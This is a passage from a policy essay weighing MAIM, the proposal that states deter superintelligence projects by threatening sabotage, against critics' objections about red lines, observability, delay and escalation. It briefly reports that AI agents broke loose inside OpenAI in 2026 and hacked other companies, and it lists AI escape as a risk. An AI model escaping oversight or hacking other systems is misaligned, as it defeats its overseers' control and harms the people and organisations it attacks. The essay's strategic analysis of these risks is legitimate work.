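The threat of sabotage also makes gambling less attractive, because a state gains little from a project that its rivals will probably wreck. But a state that expects to lose anyway may still gamble if sabotage would only return it to where it would have been. Sabotage therefore has to leave the state worse off than if it had not tried, or the state has to be able to stop its rival in turn.

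### From espionage to open conflict

Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would carry out the threat because a superintelligence project endangers them whether or not its owner keeps control of it. But a government that considers superintelligence science fiction would have no such reason to act, and many policymakers are likely to see it that way for now, according to Rendall and colleagues. They find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, though a state might take the risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

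"Superintelligence Strategy" arranges the possible responses on a ladder that rises from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on datacentres or their power plants, and then to wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They deny that they are calling for attacks, and compare themselves to Cold War analysts who described MAD without wanting a nuclear war. But they also advise states to expand their ability to disable AI projects with cyberattacks, so they are recommending the threat as well as describing it.

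Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that any state could shield a superintelligence project from attack. Nobody can reliably defend a datacentre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would struggle to cool it and could hardly enlarge it later. Hackers and disloyal employees could still do damage, and rivals would have years to sabotage its construction.

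Hendrycks and colleagues infer that MAIM is already the default, and that states only have to recognise this. Like MAD, which would continue alongside it, MAIM rests on a vulnerability that neither side can remove. But nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, so a state can hide its submarines and wait. Sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, which requires knowing what is happening inside the rival's datacentres. Sabotage also destroys only a project, not a country, which makes the threat easier to believe but lets the victim rebuild and try again.

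### Keeping the standoff stable

According to "Superintelligence Strategy", MAIM will need maintenance, as MAD did. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings that states won't fortify their datacentres, because even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival.

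"Superintelligence Strategy" also calls for each side to know the steps of escalation and the other's readiness to take them, so that nobody mistakes an attack on an AI project for the start of a general war. It recommends that governments build large datacentres far from cities, as they did with missile silos, to keep civilians away from any attack. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections. Inspectors could tell a bid for superintelligence from a datacentre that only runs chatbots, which would make sabotage by mistake less likely. The paper suggests that AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site was following the rules, so that neither side had to reveal its secrets, and that rivals could even share off-switches.

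This arrangement is not meant to last for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states can begin a slow recursion under joint supervision once shared growth has eased the rivalry, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. Tan independently recommends sharing the benefits, because a state that will receive some of them has less reason to rush.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that deterrence could ease the race. If rivals will disable any project that gets too far ahead, there is no point in racing, and slower progress gives researchers and governments time to prepare. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to become unstable if AI projects become very secure against spies and hackers. AI could make them that secure by finding and fixing flaws in their software. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, and a state might strike a datacentre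 because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there. Deterrence could also fail if a government didn't believe that its rivals saw advanced AI as a mortal threat, and pressed on without expecting a response.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang leave open whether states should pursue deterrence, because a race could also lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which is riskier. They are more confident that deterrence would be temporary. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers advance AI without huge datacentres, which would leave no obvious target to threaten. The joint recursion, or some other agreement, would have to be in place before then.

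## Whether deterrence by sabotage would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang need MAIM to last only until states can agree on something better, but several critics doubt that it would last even that long. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting advanced AI development, tested MAIM against the conditions that strategists set for any deterrent. The deterring state must declare a red line, an act that will trigger its response, and be able to see when a rival crosses it. The rival must believe that the deterring state can and will respond, and must expect to lose more from the response than it hopes to gain by crossing the line.

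Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that most complaints about MAIM are really about racing to superintelligence, which would be dangerous with or without MAIM.

### A line that nobody visibly crosses

Hendrycks gives an intelligence recursion as an example of a red line. Abecassis objects that research is automated gradually. Each new model speeds up human researchers a little more, and no single step seems worth an attack, a pattern strategists call "salami slicing". Drawing the line earlier, at the skills a recursion would need, doesn't solve the problem. A model that programs better is usually better at AI research too, and its developers can neither predict its skills precisely nor stop users from extending them later.

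Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is distinct from research in which AI only assists, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. But everyone would notice if the power grid went down, so the only ambiguity is how much damage would provoke retaliation, whereas a recursion could run for weeks before a rival learned of it.

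AI development in 2026 looks much as Abecassis expected. Rendall and colleagues describe the role of coding agents in AI engineering as crucial and arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. If so, the explosion began without a step that was clearly the moment to attack.

Under Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, AI that helps human researchers has not crossed the line, no matter how much it helps. But a project could keep a few people clicking "accept" and deny that its research was fully autonomous, and a foreign government would struggle to prove otherwise.

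A line based on dangerous skills is also hard to apply. According to Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework, in one of its AIs. Sophisticated cyberattack is one of the three skills that Hendrycks and colleagues tell governments to watch. A state that had drawn its line there would have had to decide whether OpenAI's failure to rule out the capability justified sabotage.

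Inspectors could settle such doubts, and "Superintelligence Strategy" expects the threat of sabotage to gain them access. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see without inspectors. He considers threatening something easier to identify instead, such as ordinary datacentres or targets unrelated to AI, but states tend to resist blackmail.

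Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer the charge of circularity, but their view that deterrence can start with each state's own spying and mature into inspection suggests a possible answer. If spies can see enough, rough intelligence might support a rough threat, which could then help a state obtain better intelligence.

### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

Jason Ross Arnold thinks states would see too little of each other's AI work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, he warns that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence and set off a round of sabotage and retaliation. Or they might overlook a new kind of model and let China win the race to superintelligence.

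Chips and datacentres are the easiest things to watch, but Arnold argues that algorithms matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had built with far less computing infrastructure than American developers were using. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

The standoff is also lopsided, because China has less computing power than the United States. If chips become the basis of power, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, China has more to fear from an American project than the United States has from a Chinese one, and so more reason for sabotage. China may also find it easier to monitor its rival. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that American projects will be too insecure to stop China from tracking their technical progress.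 Arnold thinks Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate, although many of them publish their models.

Even so, a lab can keep a serious event quiet for about two months, which would be a long time for rivals to miss a recursion. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and hacked other companies in July, but OpenAI did not tell the public until the end of July.

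Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms when the threat is rare. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a real bid for superintelligence in any year. Spies would detect a real bid 90% of the time, but they would also report a bid in 10% of the years without one. Real alarms would then come in 4.5% of years (0.05 × 0.9) and false ones in 9.5% (0.95 × 0.1). About two alarms in three would be false, so a government that attacked on every alarm would usually hit a harmless project.

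Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into attacking too early. They attribute this risk to the technology and propose inspections and regular talks as the remedy. They also reject the idea that a recursion might succeed within days, since most projections put it at months or years, which would give rivals time to respond. Extra time would help with a missed breakthrough, but it would help with a false alarm only if governments used it to check. Arnold fears that each would strike early because it expected the other to.

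### Delay and denial

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens further harm in response. MAIM begins as denial, since a state won't pay for a superintelligence project that it expects its rivals to wreck.

Abecassis doubts that states could wreck a rival's AI project. Developers monitor a model closely during training and can restore a saved copy if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips might be harder to destroy, because they come in different designs and sit in many buildings, and their operators can cut the power when an attack begins. Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players acting as the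 United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down but carried on. He admits that the sample is limited, but he had not yet seen any attack, even a physical one, halt AI development in a game.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not respond to the Stuxnet figure or the exercises. The figure is weaker evidence against sabotage than it looks, because it counts broken machines rather than lost time. Still, a project that lost 11% of its chips and slowed in proportion would need only about six extra weeks to finish a year's work.

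The length of delay needed depends on the danger. If a state fears that its rival will pull ahead, a delay as long as the rival's lead removes the threat. An unnamed defender of MAIM, commenting on an essay by the critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, similarly argues that the danger to a state is the gap between it and its rival, so stealing the rival's model is also a kind of maiming. But if a state fears that someone will lose control of a recursion, delay only postpones the problem. In the exercises, both sides were still moving toward a recursion.

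Missile strikes could do more damage than computer worms. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that datacentres are costly to hide, and that disabling their cooling systems, transformers or generators can take large clusters of chips offline. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted a facility in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Sabotage on that scale might well stop a project, but it would look much more like war than a cyberattack would.

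Abecassis expects MAIM to shift from denial to punishment, because a delay won't make a state give up if it hopes to dominate the world or fears that its rival will. The deterring state would have to threaten things the rival values more, including targets unrelated to AI. Strategists often regard punishment as less stable than denial.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add that a state loses about as much by abandoning its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well keep trying. This slightly overstates the case, since a state that stops early saves money and keeps its datacentres for other work.

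Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Threats aimed at a recursion could steer a determined rival towards safer methods. The rival would also have to spend money on fortifications instead of research, and ignoring every warning would reveal its intentions. Other states could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". The essay does not specify these steps, but once sabotage has failed, the main options left are punishment and war. Hendrycks and Khoja's position here is close to the one Abecassis said they would reach.

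### A prediction or a recommendation

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points and find MAIM weaker or more uncertain on each.

| What nuclear deterrence relies on | Objection to MAIM in Wildeford and Delaney | Answer from Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| An unmistakable red line | AI progresses gradually | A recursion is a usable line |
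| Attacks that are visible in time | Projects may be secret or hard to assess | Spying now, inspections later |
| Knowing who attacked | AI attacks may be hard to trace | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
| Weapons that survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether they would | MAIM does not rely on retaliation |
| A response that almost surely succeeds | Sabotage may fail | Chips and datacentres are exposed |
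| Weapons that stay under control | AI may escape | This gives rivals another reason to act |
| Shared understanding of the rules | Few officials think this way yet | Norms will adapt |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that several of these objections treat MAIM as retaliation, when it works by pre-emption. Untraceable sabotage may be easier to threaten, because the attacker has less to fear. But Hendrycks and Khoja also expect early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and the rival can't take the warning if it mistakes sabotage for an accidental failure, such as a broken cooling system.

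Wildeford and Delaney also ask whether MAIM is a prediction about what states will do or a recommendation about what they should do. The commenter under their essay concedes that the paper could have been clearer, and says that MAIM is both. In the commenter's view, states already have the means and motive to cripple each other's projects, and they should keep those projects vulnerable as technology changes. Hendrycks and Khoja don't address the question directly, but they similarly distinguish the sabotage they expect by default from the talks and inspections they would add.

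Some history supports the prediction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that threats of sabotage may be the default, and cites states' sabotage of the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. But Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built a bomb anyway. An attack on an American datacentre might provoke nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance than to risk that response.

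China might not see a threat. IAPS observes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans get there first, steal the results and put them to better use. Sabotage would then damage the research China hoped to copy.

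Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Chinese analysts are probably as alert as American ones, and that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little reason to spy on rival projects and prepare attacks. Both claims are plausible, and they show that states will have the option of sabotage. But states may not use it, since every great power prepares attacks that it never carries out.

### Whether the threat makes war likelier

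Much of the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics at RAND is about whether states would attack one another's AI projects even without MAIM. If they would, MAIM's rules and hotlines could make the attacks less dangerous, but if they wouldn't, a policy of threatening such attacks creates a new danger.

Rehman and colleagues believe that neither power could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They add that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. The result would be what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia.

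Mazarr later developed the argument in an essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which presents MAIM as the reverse of MAD. MAD was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, but under MAIM a state that waits too long loses.

Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power, and argue that a secretive, fortified race would be worse. They may be right about such a race, but Mazarr writes that so far neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect a sudden defeat. While that lasts, MAIM would use real threats to manage a danger that remains partly hypothetical.

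Under Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch foreign AI closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare society for AI-driven attacks and accidents. It would also hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want datacentres left exposed.

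Mazarr's plan relies on superintelligence arriving through many small, uneven steps, each taking years to affect military power. If a recursion compressed a decade of development into a year, the promise would become harder to keep just when it mattered most. If both powers hid their infrastructure, each would also know less about the other, even though Mazarr wants them to know more. Resilience at home would not let a state stop a rival from losing control of a recursion, whereas sabotage, despite its faults, might at least delay that danger.

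### If coming second is survivable

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller question the belief that they say drives an all-out race, which is that the first state to build human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to be able to withstand the transition whoever gets there first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. To do this, it would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop counters to an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

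James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives a reason to think this could work. To disarm a nuclear power, a state would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons in an attack it could never properly rehearse, while the defender used decoys, moved its launchers unpredictably and kept key systems off networks. A state that can still retaliate is very hard to conquer, however capable its enemy's AI is. Economic dominance is a separate worry. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes one view in which rivals catch up by investing and imitating, and another in which the leader entrenches itself permanently.

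In the exercises described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' views on first-mover advantage determined how seriously they considered steps that could help American AI but risk a crisis. Mueller argues in the collection that such beliefs matter more for stability than the facts do. A missile shield that would never work could still provoke a war if a rival expected it to work.

If Frelinger and Mueller could persuade governments, those governments would have less reason to fear defeat, and so less reason to gamble. In the earlier illustration, accepting a 10% risk of extinction beat near-certain defeat because defeat was valued at only 0.5. If resilience raised that to 0.9, gambling and holding back would score almost the same, without anyone threatening sabotage. But a government would have to trust its submarines against weapons that nobody has invented yet. Before either RAND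 alternative appeared, Hendrycks and Khoja had argued that sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

### Restraint by agreement

Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed a voluntary moratorium partly because states couldn't check on one another. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, with outside evaluators working inside the leading AI companies and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Ferguson (2026) recounts his proposal with some scorn in *AIpocalypse Now*.

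His call only slightly weakens the claim that voluntary restraint won't work, because the head of a company can't commit a state. NIPP, an American defence think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology that inspectors can't count and cap like missiles, and that China would gain from slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect wary rivals to refuse a halt unless they can detect and stop violations.

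Unlike MAIM, an agreement between governments could set a red line that both powers had signed, which would be harder to dismiss as one side's blackmail. Independent checks could also begin without anyone first threatening a datacentre. If inspectors then found a recursion under way, the signatories would still have to decide how to respond, and sabotage would be one option.
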